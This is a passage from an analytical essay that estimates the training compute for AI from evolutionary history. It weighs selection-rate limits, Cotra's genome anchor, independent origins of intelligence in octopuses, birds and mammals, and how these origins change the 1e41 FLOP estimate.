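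### Whether sex raises the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which sexual reproduction makes selection much faster. As Worden describes it, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If children are copies of one parent plus mutations, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If children combine the genomes of two parents, it gains on the order of the square root of G bits per generation.

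For example, if a genome has 10,000 positions that start out random, animals have 5,000 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 40. Sex then shuffles the survivors' genes, so the standard deviation among their children is again about 50, and selection can raise the average by a similar amount in the next generation. Without sex, good positions that arise in two different animals can never be combined in one descendant. For a genome of 1e8 bits, the model with sex allows gains of about 10,000 bits per generation.

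Worden calls the assumption that fitness is a simple sum "absurd". How a protein folds, for example, depends in a highly complex way on its whole sequence. The Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions that gives cells energy, needs all of its enzymes, so fitness is at least a product of many terms. He adds that good variants are rare and take many generations to discover, whereas the population in MacKay's model has them from the start.

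The point about products is a weaker objection than he suggests. Survival in MacKay's model depends only on each animal's rank, and a product of positive terms ranks animals in the same order as the sum of the terms' logarithms. The model has a much bigger problem when a variant helps in combination with some genes and harms in combination with others. *The “New Synthesis”* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Adaptation is most efficient when a great many genes each have a tiny effect. A sharp cut-off between survivors and the rest can make it more efficient still, but arbitrary interactions between genes make it less efficient.

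Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a general bound on the information gained per generation. They find that selection gathers and keeps information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each position, a condition that fits the many traits that depend on large numbers of genes. MacKay's model is therefore closer to real animals than Worden claims. Worden also concedes that his mathematics for sexual populations was not rigorous. One bit per generation is a convenient benchmark, but nobody has shown that it is an upper limit for sexual animals.

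### What one bit per generation allows

At one generation a year, there have been about 6e8 generations since the first neurons. At one bit per generation, that makes 6e8 bits, or 75 megabytes. The human genome has about 3e9 pairs of bases (the letters of DNA), and each pair takes two bits, so the genome can store about 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The table compares these figures with the other estimates and with figures for the period since humans and chimpanzees split, based on 7 million years and 25 years per generation.

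| Calculation | Generations | Bits per generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the first neurons, at the benchmark rate | 6e8 | 1 | 75 megabytes |
| Kimura, since the Cambrian began | 5e8, if yearly | 0.29 | About 12.5 megabytes |
| Worden, design of the brain only | 1e8 | 0.1 | 1.25 megabytes |
| Since the human-chimpanzee split, at the benchmark rate | 2.8e5 | 1 | 35 kilobytes |
| Storage capacity of the human genome | – | – | 750 megabytes |

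The first and last rows are consistent. Genomes already held information when neurons appeared, and much of the DNA in a human cell may have no function that selection could have shaped.

The figure for the human line, 35 kilobytes, is only about the size of a 6,000-word plain-text document, and it has to cover upright walking, hands, skin and disease resistance as well as the brain. Worden concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits. He counts two million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. With 25-year generations the count is 80,000, still a tiny share of the generations in which brains have evolved, so the correction does not affect his conclusion.

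Under MacKay's model, selection could rework all 1e8 bits of a genome in some tens of thousands of generations, at 10,000 bits per generation. The human line has had 280,000 generations, so the limit would then give us almost no information about how much of the brain is new.

The benchmark also depends on how many offspring a species has. For an animal that lays 100,000 eggs, Worden's formula allows nearly 16 bits per generation, which over 6e8 generations adds up to more than the human genome can hold. But most eggs die through bad luck, and random deaths add no information. The limit also applies only to long-term averages. In Worden's example, a mole-like species that has lost its eyes but kept the genes for them could regain them within a few generations.

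Selection must also use part of its strength to remove harmful mutations. Yudkowsky concluded from this that the meaningful DNA specifying a human fits in at most 25 megabytes. A short calculation gives the same number. With about one mutation per 1e8 bases per generation, a genome with 1e8 useful bases acquires about one new error each generation, which is about as much as one bit of selection can remove. At two bits per base, 1e8 bases hold 25 megabytes.

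A commenter in *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?* objected that this confuses bits of selection, each of which halves the possibilities, with bits of storage in DNA. The objection has force because one kind doesn't convert to the other at a fixed rate. For example, if an animal with five harmful mutations dies childless, a single death removes all five.

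### A compute estimate based on the genome

Converting bits into FLOP requires a theory of how a search uses computation. Cotra supplied one in another of her hypotheses, the genome anchor. It assumes that transformative AI needs about as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the human genome has bytes, 7.5e8. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and did not have to search among all possible large brains.

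She assumed the AI would run at about 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the human brain. She also assumed researchers would need a long time to tell whether a change had helped, just as evolution had to wait a generation. She put this delay at one to 32 years of the AI's experience, averaging about five. Five years at 1e16 FLOP/s is about 1.6e24 FLOP for each piece of feedback. Her median estimate for the whole training run was about 3e33 FLOP, enough for roughly two billion pieces of feedback, or two to three per parameter.

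Two billion lifetimes is about 21 orders of magnitude below the bottom of Baum's range. Epoch AI explains that the genome anchor assumes a search that uses gradients, which makes it much more efficient than evolution's. A gradient shows how the result would change if each parameter moved slightly, so one test can guide changes to all 7.5e8 parameters at once. An animal's life provides only one number, how many offspring it had.

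Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%, the same as the evolution anchor, and doubted both interpretations of it. One is that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters. She was quite sceptical of this because each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per time step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Researchers would probably need to understand how genes build a brain, or invent something equally good. Even then, she had little evidence that gradient methods could search such a space.

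On the other reading, the network is ordinary, and the genome only indicates how many of the things it learns need generation-long feedback. She found this more plausible but tested it by considering a mouse-like system. Since mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same size, that system would also need 7.5e8 parameters. At 1e11 FLOP/s and one hour of experience per parameter, training it to learn new video games would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Nobody had such a system then despite various attempts, which she counted as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

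She also noted that a more careful version would account for what fraction of the genome shapes the relevant features of the brain. This could change the estimate substantially. If the feedback needed is proportional to the number of parameters, replacing 750 megabytes with the benchmark's 75 megabytes lowers the estimate from 3e33 FLOP to 3e32. Using Worden's figure of 1.25 megabytes for brain design lowers it to 5e30.

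### Measuring the space of possible brains

Jennifer Lin proposed starting from the designs that evolution had to choose among. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe her proposal, a researcher would first estimate the size of a space of architectures that includes the brains evolution produced, then calculate what various search methods would need to find general intelligence in that space. A grid search, which tries every combination in turn, would give an upper bound.

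That bound is probably useless for any realistic search space. If testing one design takes 1e24 FLOP, the computation of a human brain over 32 years, then 1e41 FLOP is enough for 1e17 tests, and a grid search could cover only 17 features with ten settings each. Evolution cannot have worked that way, so the computation its search needed depended much more on the connections between good designs than on the number of possible designs.

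Ahuja and Schmidt did not feel able to quantify Lin's proposal. Informed guesses differ widely on whether the brain depends on some special architecture outside the space of current algorithms. In an exchange with Lin under *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, a commenter put her probability at about 50%, Cotra's at 10% and his own at no more than 5%. Lin accepted this description and replied that uncertainty about the question might dominate disagreements over timelines.

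### Which measures repeated origins can change

Repeated origins of intelligence bear most directly on the number of fitness evaluations. After the ancestors of crows and primates separated, selection in one lineage could not improve the other. If both lineages then evolved flexible problem-solving, each did so using only the evaluations of its own members and what their common ancestors had already evolved. Each additional origin also lowers the average number of evaluations per success, because the planet's evaluations produced one more success.

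To convert evaluations into computation, we also need to know how much computing each animal's brain did, because two lineages with equal numbers of animals can differ a millionfold in FLOP. The size of Lin's space is even harder to infer. It can be enormous even if it holds several workable designs, as separate origins might suggest.

Repeated origins of intelligence affect the information measure least. We cannot tell from the number of origins how many bits each one took, because each lineage started with genes inherited from the common ancestor. The time since the split gives at most a rough ceiling. A lineage that has been separate for 300 million yearly generations could have added 37.5 megabytes at the benchmark rate. Repeated origins would not change the genome anchor at all, because Cotra took its 7.5e8 parameters from the size of the human genome, which does not depend on whether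 crows also evolved intelligence.

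## Which abilities arose more than once, and from what starting point

Whether an ability arose separately in two lineages depends on what their last common ancestor could do. Biologists infer that ancestor's abilities from the brains and behaviour of its living descendants. This is fairly easy for octopuses and humans, whose common ancestor was a tiny worm, but harder for elephants and humans, because their common ancestor was already a mammal.

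The number of origins also depends on how demanding the ability is. A great many animals can learn from experience, but only humans do algebra. The complex learning, memory and tool use that Shulman and Bostrom count as convergent fall between these two levels, and can be called flexible problem-solving. An animal with this ability learns to deal with unfamiliar situations, remembers what worked and, in most of these lineages, uses objects as tools.

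### Six candidate lineages

There is a good case that six groups of animals can solve problems flexibly. The dates in the table for octopuses, elephants and chimpanzees come from Shulman and Bostrom. They put the split between birds and mammals at about 300 million years ago, but brain researchers now usually put it at about 320 million. The dolphin range comes from Shulman's slides, which date the first mammals to 280 million years ago and the first primates to between 55 and 85 million. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans was a mammal but not a primate, so it must have lived between those dates.

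The third column compares each date with the 600 million years Cotra allowed for the whole history of neurons, to show how much of that history each lineage has spent apart from ours.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans (years ago) | Share of neural history spent apart | Nervous system | Example of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million | At least 93% | About 5e8 neurons | Unscrewing jars, carrying shells as shields |
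| Crows and ravens | About 320 million | 53% | Brain of about 10 grams | Bending a wire into a hook |
| Parrots | About 320 million | 53% | Brain of about 10 grams | Counting and identifying objects |
| Dolphins and whales | 55 to 280 million | 9% to 47% | – | Advanced cognition, but perhaps no limbs fit for tool use |
| Elephants | About 100 million | 17% | – | Tool use, a sense of number |
| Great apes (chimpanzees) | About 6 million | 1% | Brain of about 400 grams | Anticipating where a mistaken person will search |

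The dates are accurate enough for counting origins. Moving the bird split from 300 to 320 million years ago raises the share from 50% to 53%, and an error of 20 million years in the elephant date would have an equally small effect.

Nervous system sizes are harder to use. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that an octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly 10,000 times as many as most other molluscs and over 100 times as many as a bee. Cotra's figures for worms and people imply between 33 and 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron. At those rates, an octopus would perform between 1.7e10 and 5e12 FLOP/s, at most 1/200 of her figure for a human brain.

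Brain weight is a poor proxy for neuron count. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) mentions the high density of cells in bird brains as part of the usual explanation. A crow's brain therefore probably does more computing than one would expect from its weight.

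Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object to ranking animals by neuron numbers at all. Much of a brain deals with sensing and moving, and they see no clear line between those functions and thinking. In primates, for example, the later stages of visual processing also take part in working memory and handling numbers. This is a fair objection to using neuron counts to measure intelligence, but it matters much less for an estimate of computation, which includes every neuron whatever its function.

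Population sizes are the weakest input to a compute estimate, which needs the average number of animals alive over tens or hundreds of millions of years, including all the extinct relatives on the same branch. Even an exact count of today's crows or elephants would be a poor guide to that average. The human population before agriculture, under ten million, is a rough guide for one large-brained species over a short period.

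### How good the behavioural evidence is

In one of the clearest tests, researchers put a small bucket of food inside a vertical tube and gave a crow named Betty a straight piece of wire. With no prior training, she bent the wire into a hook and used it to retrieve the bucket. One bird is weak evidence about a species, but Shulman and Bostrom add that wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, pass on their patterns of tool use, and deceive other crows to protect hidden food.

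The evidence for parrots includes Alex, an African grey who could count and identify objects. Quanta Magazine also mentions cockatoos that open booby-trapped rubbish bins. For great apes, Barton and Barrett cite false-belief experiments, in which apes anticipate that an actor who is wrong about where something is will search in the wrong place.

Byrne, Bates and Moss argue in a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom that elephants are comparable to great apes in tool use, number sense, empathy and the mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to guide actions towards its own body. Barton and Barrett note that some fish also use their reflections in this way, so the mirror test is now weaker evidence. Either the test requires less than researchers once assumed, or fish belong on the list too. The case for elephants is stronger if it rests on tool use and number sense.

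*NSF Workshop Report* explains that bare laboratory tanks may suppress the flexibility that octopuses show in the wild, and that tasks designed for land vertebrates are hard to adapt for them. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that octopuses lack an ability. The positive evidence includes octopuses that escape from tanks, solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields, but some of this is closer to anecdote than experiment. The behavioural evidence is therefore weaker for octopuses than for crows, although octopuses are by far the stronger case for intelligence having evolved independently.

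Barton and Barrett think arguments about whether an animal has a particular cognitive ability never end because comparative psychologists define cognition as the manipulation of inner representations, and behaviour can be consistent with representations without proving that they exist. For example, New Caledonian crows select tools that they will need later, but researchers still disagree about whether this shows that a crow can represent its own future needs. Scrub jays behave as if they remember what they hid, where and when, but researchers cautiously call this "episodic-like" memory.

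They also suspect that researchers look for human abilities in other animals and then call the result convergence. They note that crows are called "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether humans are wingless crows. They expect that animals with very different bodies and senses will mostly have evolved different ways of thinking.

If they are right, it makes no sense to count how many times an inner faculty such as foresight or general intelligence arose. But Betty did get the bucket, whatever the explanation. We can still count the origins of abilities if we define them by what animals can do and accept that two lineages may do similar things by quite different means.

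### From a worm to an octopus

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses had neurons, synapses and an extremely simple nervous system. It was an ancestor of earthworms too, and of the nematodes that account for most of Cotra's estimate. If neurons first appeared when Cotra estimates, the octopus and human lines share at most about 40 million years of neural history.

In *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of this ancestor in the bobtail squid, a relative of the octopus. They measured gene activity in 98,537 squid cells, many of them from the retina and the optic lobes, the parts of the brain that process vision. Squids and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, although their common ancestor had no eye that could form an image.

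A vertebrate retina contains several types of neuron that process the signal before it goes to the brain. In the squid retina, by contrast, the team found only four types of cell, two of them light-sensitive, while the optic lobes contained 26 cell populations. This fits the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's century-old idea that the outer part of the squid's optic lobe does the processing that the inner retina does in vertebrates.

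Comparisons with vertebrates and arthropods suggest that the ancestor's eye may already have had two types of light-sensitive cell and two populations of neurons. Gavriouchkina and colleagues present this as a possible scenario and note that many biologists think the ancestor had only a simple network of neurons. Even in this scenario, the ancestor had a few specialised cells and nothing resembling an octopus's brain.

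Many animal lineages inherited much the same neural genes, which are older than the brains that use them, but most of those lineages remained simple. The squid makes and breaks down neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, with sets of genes that have stayed fairly stable across most of the animal kingdom. Its lineage added many new genes for the receptors that detect those chemicals. However, segmented worms have a similarly varied set of neural genes, so one study concluded that a rich set of genes is not enough to explain the complexity of nervous systems in cephalopods (octopuses, squids, cuttlefish and nautiluses).

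Octopuses, squids and cuttlefish probably count as one origin. *Giant genome of the vampire squid* dates the split between their line and the nautiluses to about 422 million years ago, and the split between octopuses and squids to 260–235 million years ago. The simplest explanation for complex behaviour on both sides of the later split is that their common ancestor already had a large brain.

Cephalopods also live differently from apes and crows. Most are solitary, many die after breeding once, and some eat each other. Because cephalopods have no stable social groups to manage, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* attributes their large brains to the problems of finding food. This supports the view that flexible problem-solving does not require one particular kind of social life.

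### From a lizard-like animal to birds and mammals

Birds and mammals started from a much more advanced position, because their common ancestor, a lizard-like animal, already had the basic vertebrate brain. According to *Pallial patterning and the origin of the isocortex*, the cerebral hemispheres of all vertebrates have an upper part, the pallium, which receives most information from the senses, and a lower part, the subpallium, which is mainly involved in movement. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections and functions of the cortex back to the earliest vertebrates.

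From this shared plan, mammals and birds evolved pallia that look very different. The mammalian neocortex has six layers, while birds have clusters of neurons, most of them in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the circuits in these clusters resemble those of the neocortex, and he concluded that both groups had inherited them. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the dorsal ventricular ridge grow from different regions of the pallium, and this suggested to him that they had evolved separately.

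Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 tested these ideas with newer methods. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. In all three animals, a sensory circuit has the same basic steps. One neuron receives sensory signals relayed by the thalamus and passes them to an integrating neuron, which passes them to a third neuron that sends them out of the pallium.

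The team injected embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, then checked where the marked neurons ended up. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive input form first. In the mouse neocortex, the input-receiving neurons form after some other neurons, and the integrating neurons of the upper layers form last. But in the chick's hyperpallium, when a neuron forms does not predict its function.

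Geckos have one circuit that develops like the mouse's and another that develops like the chick's. Mammals may therefore have kept an older way of building the upper part of the pallium that birds lost. But the gecko result comes from only two or three embryos at each stage, too few for statistical analysis.

They also compared gene activity in early-forming neurons from chick and mouse, about 3,000 from each. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, looked much alike in the two species, but excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, did not. When they grouped the cells by similarity, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, while none of the four inhibitory groups did.

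Zaremba and colleagues obtained a similar result from a far larger sample of 91,829 chicken cells, which they compared with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron had clear counterparts in the mouse, as did several types of excitatory neuron in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Most excitatory neurons elsewhere had diverged, but some in the chicken's mesopallium resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

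The final version of *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* adds that two parts of the bird pallium, one at the top and one at the bottom, become more similar in gene activity as the embryo matures. If gene activity can converge within a single brain, similar gene activity in two species is weak evidence that they inherited it from a common ancestor.

The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. Inhibitory neurons again matched closely, excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees, and the mesopallium was again closest to the deep layers of the cortex. This agreement makes the overall pattern more convincing because it comes from a different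 kind of data.

Experts still disagree about whether the findings support Karten or Puelles. Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fit Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on chicks, mice and geckos and co-led the chicken atlas, said both were right.

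The number of origins does not depend on this dispute. None of the three studies examined a crow or a parrot. They concern sensory circuits that chickens, mice and geckos have, and geckos cannot do what Betty did. Even if the common ancestor of birds and mammals had the complete circuit, it probably lacked flexible problem-solving. The dispute does affect how much of the design each lineage still had to evolve after the split. Crows and apes both started with a useful circuit if Karten was right, but had to evolve much of it separately if Puelles was.

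### How many origins

The lowest defensible count is three origins, in octopuses, birds and mammals. Crows and parrots count as one origin, and elephants, dolphins and apes as another, because each group's common ancestor may already have had some of the ability. There is some reason to think so. Rats solve problems in ways consistent with remembering past events, according to Barton and Barrett, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. If modest versions of these abilities are widespread among mammals and birds, the cleverest species may have extended abilities they inherited.

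Octopuses seem to belong in the count, because they carry shells for later use, which would be considered tool use in any other animal. Leaving them out because of doubts about the evidence would reduce the count to two.

The highest count is six, one for each row of the table. It assumes that the common ancestor of elephants, dolphins and apes fell well short of all three, and that the common ancestor of crows and parrots fell well short of both. These assumptions are plausible, but the brain studies of 2025 do not test either. A less demanding standard would raise the count. For example, fish would be on the list if using a mirror were enough, but that ability is even further from human intelligence.

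A reasonable range is therefore three to six separate origins. One is our own, the great-ape lineage we share with chimpanzees. Because of the observation selection effect, only the other two to five are evidence of how easily the ability evolves, and only about its evolution from the first neurons onwards.

The range applies only to flexible problem-solving at about the level of crows, elephants and octopuses. For human-level intelligence the count is one.

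## How repeated origins lower the estimate, and by how much

The argument from repeated origins to a smaller search has four premises:

- Animal brains performed about 1e41 FLOP between the first neurons and today.
- During that time, three to six lineages separately evolved flexible problem-solving.
- Selection in one lineage did not improve the brains of another, so each success drew on only part of the total.
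- A new search that did as much computing as one of those parts would probably succeed too.
- Conclusion: finding this ability takes less than 1e41 FLOP, perhaps much less.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much of evolution's computation to assign to each independent origin of intelligence. Depending on the answer, the estimate falls by less than a factor of two or by a factor of several million.

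### Dividing the total by the number of origins

The simplest method is to divide the total compute by the number of origins. If the ability arose five times, the average is 1e41 / 5 = 2e40 FLOP per origin. In the same way, a company whose buses break down five times in a million miles can expect an average of one breakdown every 200,000 miles.

| Separate origins | Cost per origin (FLOP) | Saving (orders of magnitude) |
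|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5e40 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.3e40 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2e40 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.7e40 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1e40 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1e38 | 3.0 |

In orders of magnitude, the reduction equals the logarithm of the number of origins, so it grows very slowly. Counting crows and parrots once or twice doesn't change the estimate by more than a few tenths of an order of magnitude. The number of nematodes alive today, one input to the 1e41 estimate, is uncertain by more than that. A reduction of three orders of magnitude would take a thousand separate origins. A lower standard of intelligence might raise the count that high, but the result would then be an estimate of the compute needed for a lesser ability.

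The human lineage should not count because of the observation selection effect. The other two to five origins give an estimate of 2e40 to 5e40 FLOP per origin.

Counts this small also make the estimate sensitive to luck. If origins happen at random, at a constant average rate per FLOP, then two origins outside the human line give a 95% range of about 1.4e40 to 4e41 FLOP for the true average compute per origin, and five give a range of about 9e39 to 6e40. An engineer would also want to plan for more compute than the average. If an origin takes 2e40 FLOP on average, a search of that size has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 90% chance requires 4.6e40 FLOP, only a third of an order of magnitude below the whole-history total.

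Repeated origins do more to rule out high estimates than to support low ones. They make it unlikely that evolution on Earth was so lucky that the compute required could be far higher than the whole-history total. On the same random model, if an origin needed 1e42 FLOP on average, the chance of two or more origins outside the human line would be about one in 200. If it needed 1e43 FLOP, the chance would be about one in 20,000. Octopuses and crows therefore make 1e41 FLOP a much safer estimate for this ability, even though they barely reduce it.

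The model also counts against very low estimates. If 1e38 FLOP of undirected search were usually enough to produce intelligence, 1e41 FLOP should have produced about a thousand origins, but biologists have identified six at most. Anyone proposing a much lower estimate has to explain why so few lineages evolved intelligence.

### Counting only the successful branch

Counting only the computation done within one successful lineage lowers the estimate much more. Neither Cotra nor Shulman and Bostrom worked out that amount, but their figures allow a rough calculation.

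For birds, the calculation needs four inputs. According to Cosmos' *There are about 50 billion birds alive today*, the median estimate of the number of wild birds is 50 billion. An average of 2e8 neurons per bird is an assumption, chosen as a round number somewhat below the octopus's 5e8. Cotra's figure for the human brain works out at 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron. The period is 1e8 years, or 3.15e15 seconds, which is roughly how long modern birds have existed. The product is:

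5e10 birds × 2e8 neurons × 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron × 3.15e15 seconds = 3e38 FLOP

That is about 2.5 orders of magnitude below the whole-history total, but the inputs are uncertain. Cosmos gives the mean of the same population estimates as 428 billion, more than eight times the median. An older review estimated 200 to 400 billion birds, and Smithsonian Magazine attributes the gap to different methods, not to a fall in the number of birds. Humans also have unusually many synapses per neuron, so 1e4 FLOP/s may be too high for a bird's neuron. The bird and mammal lineages split about 320 million years ago, so the full branch leading to birds is more than three times as long as the history of modern birds.

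| Change to the bird calculation | Branch cost (FLOP) | Saving (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3e38 | 2.5 |
| 428 billion birds | 3e39 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, with nematodes unchanged | 3e37 | 3.5 |
| 320 million years | 1e39 | 2.0 |
| 428 billion birds and 320 million years | 9e39 | 1.1 |

The last two rows are calculated as if the reptiles at the start of the branch had been as numerous as birds and had as many neurons each, which may be an overestimate. Nobody knows how many of these reptiles there were.

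The same method gives a far lower figure for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. That split was about 6 million years ago, or 1.9e14 seconds. If between 1e5 and 1e6 hominins were alive at any time, and each brain performed 1e15 FLOP/s, the branch used about 2e34 to 2e35 FLOP, roughly six or seven orders of magnitude below the total.

These population figures are assumptions. The higher one matches the million individuals per generation that *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses for *Homo sapiens*. Shulman and Bostrom's ceiling of ten million people before agriculture would raise the result to 2e36 FLOP. But early hominins had much smaller brains than modern people. Moravec put a chimpanzee's brain at a third the size of a human's, so using the modern figure throughout could overstate the compute by up to about a factor of three.

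The hominin figure also measures something different from the bird figure. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could probably already solve problems flexibly, so the hominin figure covers only the compute needed to get from ape to human intelligence. That step happened only once, so there is no other lineage in which to check whether it usually takes so little compute.

For octopuses, the estimate depends heavily on where the branch starts. Their side of the split from vertebrates also includes nematodes and insects. If the octopus branch includes that whole side, as the bird branch includes every kind of bird, it contains nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP and barely lowers the estimate. A narrower branch could start 422 million years ago, when the ancestors of octopuses and squids split from those of nautiluses. There are no good population figures for that branch, but it would match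 the birds' 3e38 FLOP if about 5 billion to 1.4 trillion octopus-sized brains had been alive at any given time. The range is wide because an octopus neuron might perform anywhere from 33 to 1e4 FLOP/s.

Starting the count later always gives a smaller compute estimate for a branch, because it leaves out the earlier computation. But an engineer starting from nothing would also have to find whatever the branch inherited. When the bird branch began, about 47% of neural history had passed, and animal brains had done about 5e40 FLOP of the total.

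### The lineages that failed

Suppose an oil company drills 330 wells and strikes oil in five. Because the company could not tell beforehand which wells would succeed, the average cost of a strike is the cost of drilling 66 wells, not just one.

An estimate based on the compute in one successful branch leaves out the branches that failed. The whole-history total is enough compute for about 330 branches the size of the bird branch. If five succeeded, a branch of that size had about a 1.5% chance of success, so a search that started branches without knowing which would succeed would need about 66 attempts. At 3e38 FLOP each, that comes to 2e40 FLOP, which equals the whole-history total divided by the five origins.

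The match follows from the algebra. Suppose the total is split among N branches that each use b FLOP, and k of them succeed. One success then takes N/k attempts on average, or b × N/k FLOP. Since b × N is the whole-history total, this equals the total divided by k. The size of the branch cancels out, so it makes no difference whether birds used 3e37 or 3e39 FLOP.

For hominins, the correction removes the whole reduction, because human-level intelligence has one known origin and the compute per origin is therefore the full 1e41 FLOP. Some lineages that did not reach human-level intelligence came close by at least one measure. Moravec (1984) wrote in *Robots That Rove* that some dolphin species have brains and bodies of the same mass as ours and have had them for more generations. If so, a human-sized brain was not enough to make the hominin outcome likely, and someone predicting a few million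 years ago which large-brained mammals would reach human-level intelligence might well have chosen dolphins.

### Telling in advance which branch will succeed

The compute used by the successful branch alone would be the right figure if a search could predict that branch and ignore the others, or if engineers could steer selection so that the branch they chose was almost sure to succeed. Partial prediction would save some of the compute. For example, if a sign visible in advance rules out 99% of the computing without ruling out any of the successes, the compute needed falls by a factor of 100.

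Moravec proposed one such sign, the ability to move around. An animal that travels keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong move can kill it, so it benefits from methods that work in many settings. He noted that neither plants nor animals that stay put, such as sponges and clams, show any tendency towards intelligence. Octopuses and squids come from the same group as clams, but they took up an active life and became clever.

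Using this sign would save almost no computation. Moravec estimated that about a hundred neurons are enough for most animals that stay in one place, so leaving those animals out removes very little. Nematodes account for nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP, and they would stay in because they move.

Another possible sign is the loss of a shell. Scientific American notes that some cephalopods became smart as their bodies changed and their shells moved inside or disappeared. But slugs also lost their shells and still have small nervous systems, so a sign that fits one success in hindsight can also fit many lineages that did not become intelligent.

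Body size is more promising. In an appendix to his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) observed that nearly all natural systems with abilities of interest to AI are large mobile animals. He attributed the limits of insects to an apparent minimum size for nerve cells, which means a small body has room for only a simple brain. A search that used this rule could stop simulating worms and insects once it had larger animals.

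Today's birds perform about 1e23 FLOP/s, based on the figures above. If all large mobile animals together averaged ten times that, they performed 1e40 FLOP over the whole period, or 2e39 FLOP for each of five origins. Counting only these animals would then lower the estimate per origin by roughly 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.7 from just dividing the original estimate by five. The factor of ten is only a guess, since it depends on the numbers of fish, reptiles and mammals over hundreds of millions of years.

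This intermediate figure is easier to defend than the branch cost, because it only requires engineers to know that a nervous system of 302 neurons is too small. But it leaves out the computing in worms, some of which may have been needed to find a nervous system that still worked when it grew. The ancestors of every clever animal were once tiny worms, and most worm lineages never evolved large brains. Engineers could skip that part of the computing only if they already had a nervous system that worked at larger sizes.

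### When the origins happened

Dividing the total compute by the number of origins assumes that an origin was equally likely at any time. Five origins over 600 million years should then be fairly well spread out, with the first about 100 million years after the start, and a fifth of the compute would be a reasonable estimate of what one origin requires. But if all five came near the end, a search that stopped after using a fifth of the compute would have found nothing.

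Another approach is to estimate from the record how much computing came before the first success. If animal brains did about the same amount of computing each year, this total depends only on when that success occurred.

| Date of the first origin (years ago) | Share of neural history already past | Computing before it (FLOP) | Saving (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 33% | 3.3e40 | 0.5 |
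| 260 million | 57% | 5.7e40 | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 83% | 8.3e40 | 0.1 |

The middle row applies if the common ancestor of octopuses and squids already had a large brain and could solve problems flexibly. The fossil record does little to settle whether it did. Octopuses have no hard parts except a beak, so few fossilise, and a fossil would be weak evidence of what the animal could do.

The evidence for vertebrates suggests late origins. Moravec wrote that brain size changed little while our ancestors were amphibians and reptiles, then rose sharply about 100 million years ago, as mammals became more mobile. If origins were equally likely at any time in a 600-million-year period, the chance that all would fall in the last 100 million years would be one in 216 for three origins and about one in 7,800 for five. Late origins in every lineage would be good evidence that something had to build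 up first, or that something had delayed all the lineages.

The record may make the origins look later than they were, for two reasons. Biologists test living animals, so they would miss an intelligent lineage that died out 200 million years ago. An ability can also be much older than its best-known examples. Moravec describes reversal-learning experiments, in which a researcher trains an animal to choose one response for a reward and then switches which response earns the reward. Most animals take longer to learn the new rule than they took to learn the first. Primates and virtually all birds learn from the first switch and adjust to later ones almost immediately. If nearly all birds can do this, they probably inherited the ability from an early bird that lived long before crows. But reversal learning is simpler than bending a wire into a hook, so it suggests an early date for only some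 of what crows can do.

#### A shared cause

One explanation for the late origins of intelligence is that dinosaurs were so dominant during the Mesozoic era, from about 252 to 66 million years ago, that more intelligent animals could not evolve. The mass extinction at the end of the era would then have removed this obstacle for both birds and mammals. Fossil-based estimates of brain size relative to body size seem to show no overall increase during the Mesozoic, followed by a rise after the dinosaurs died out.

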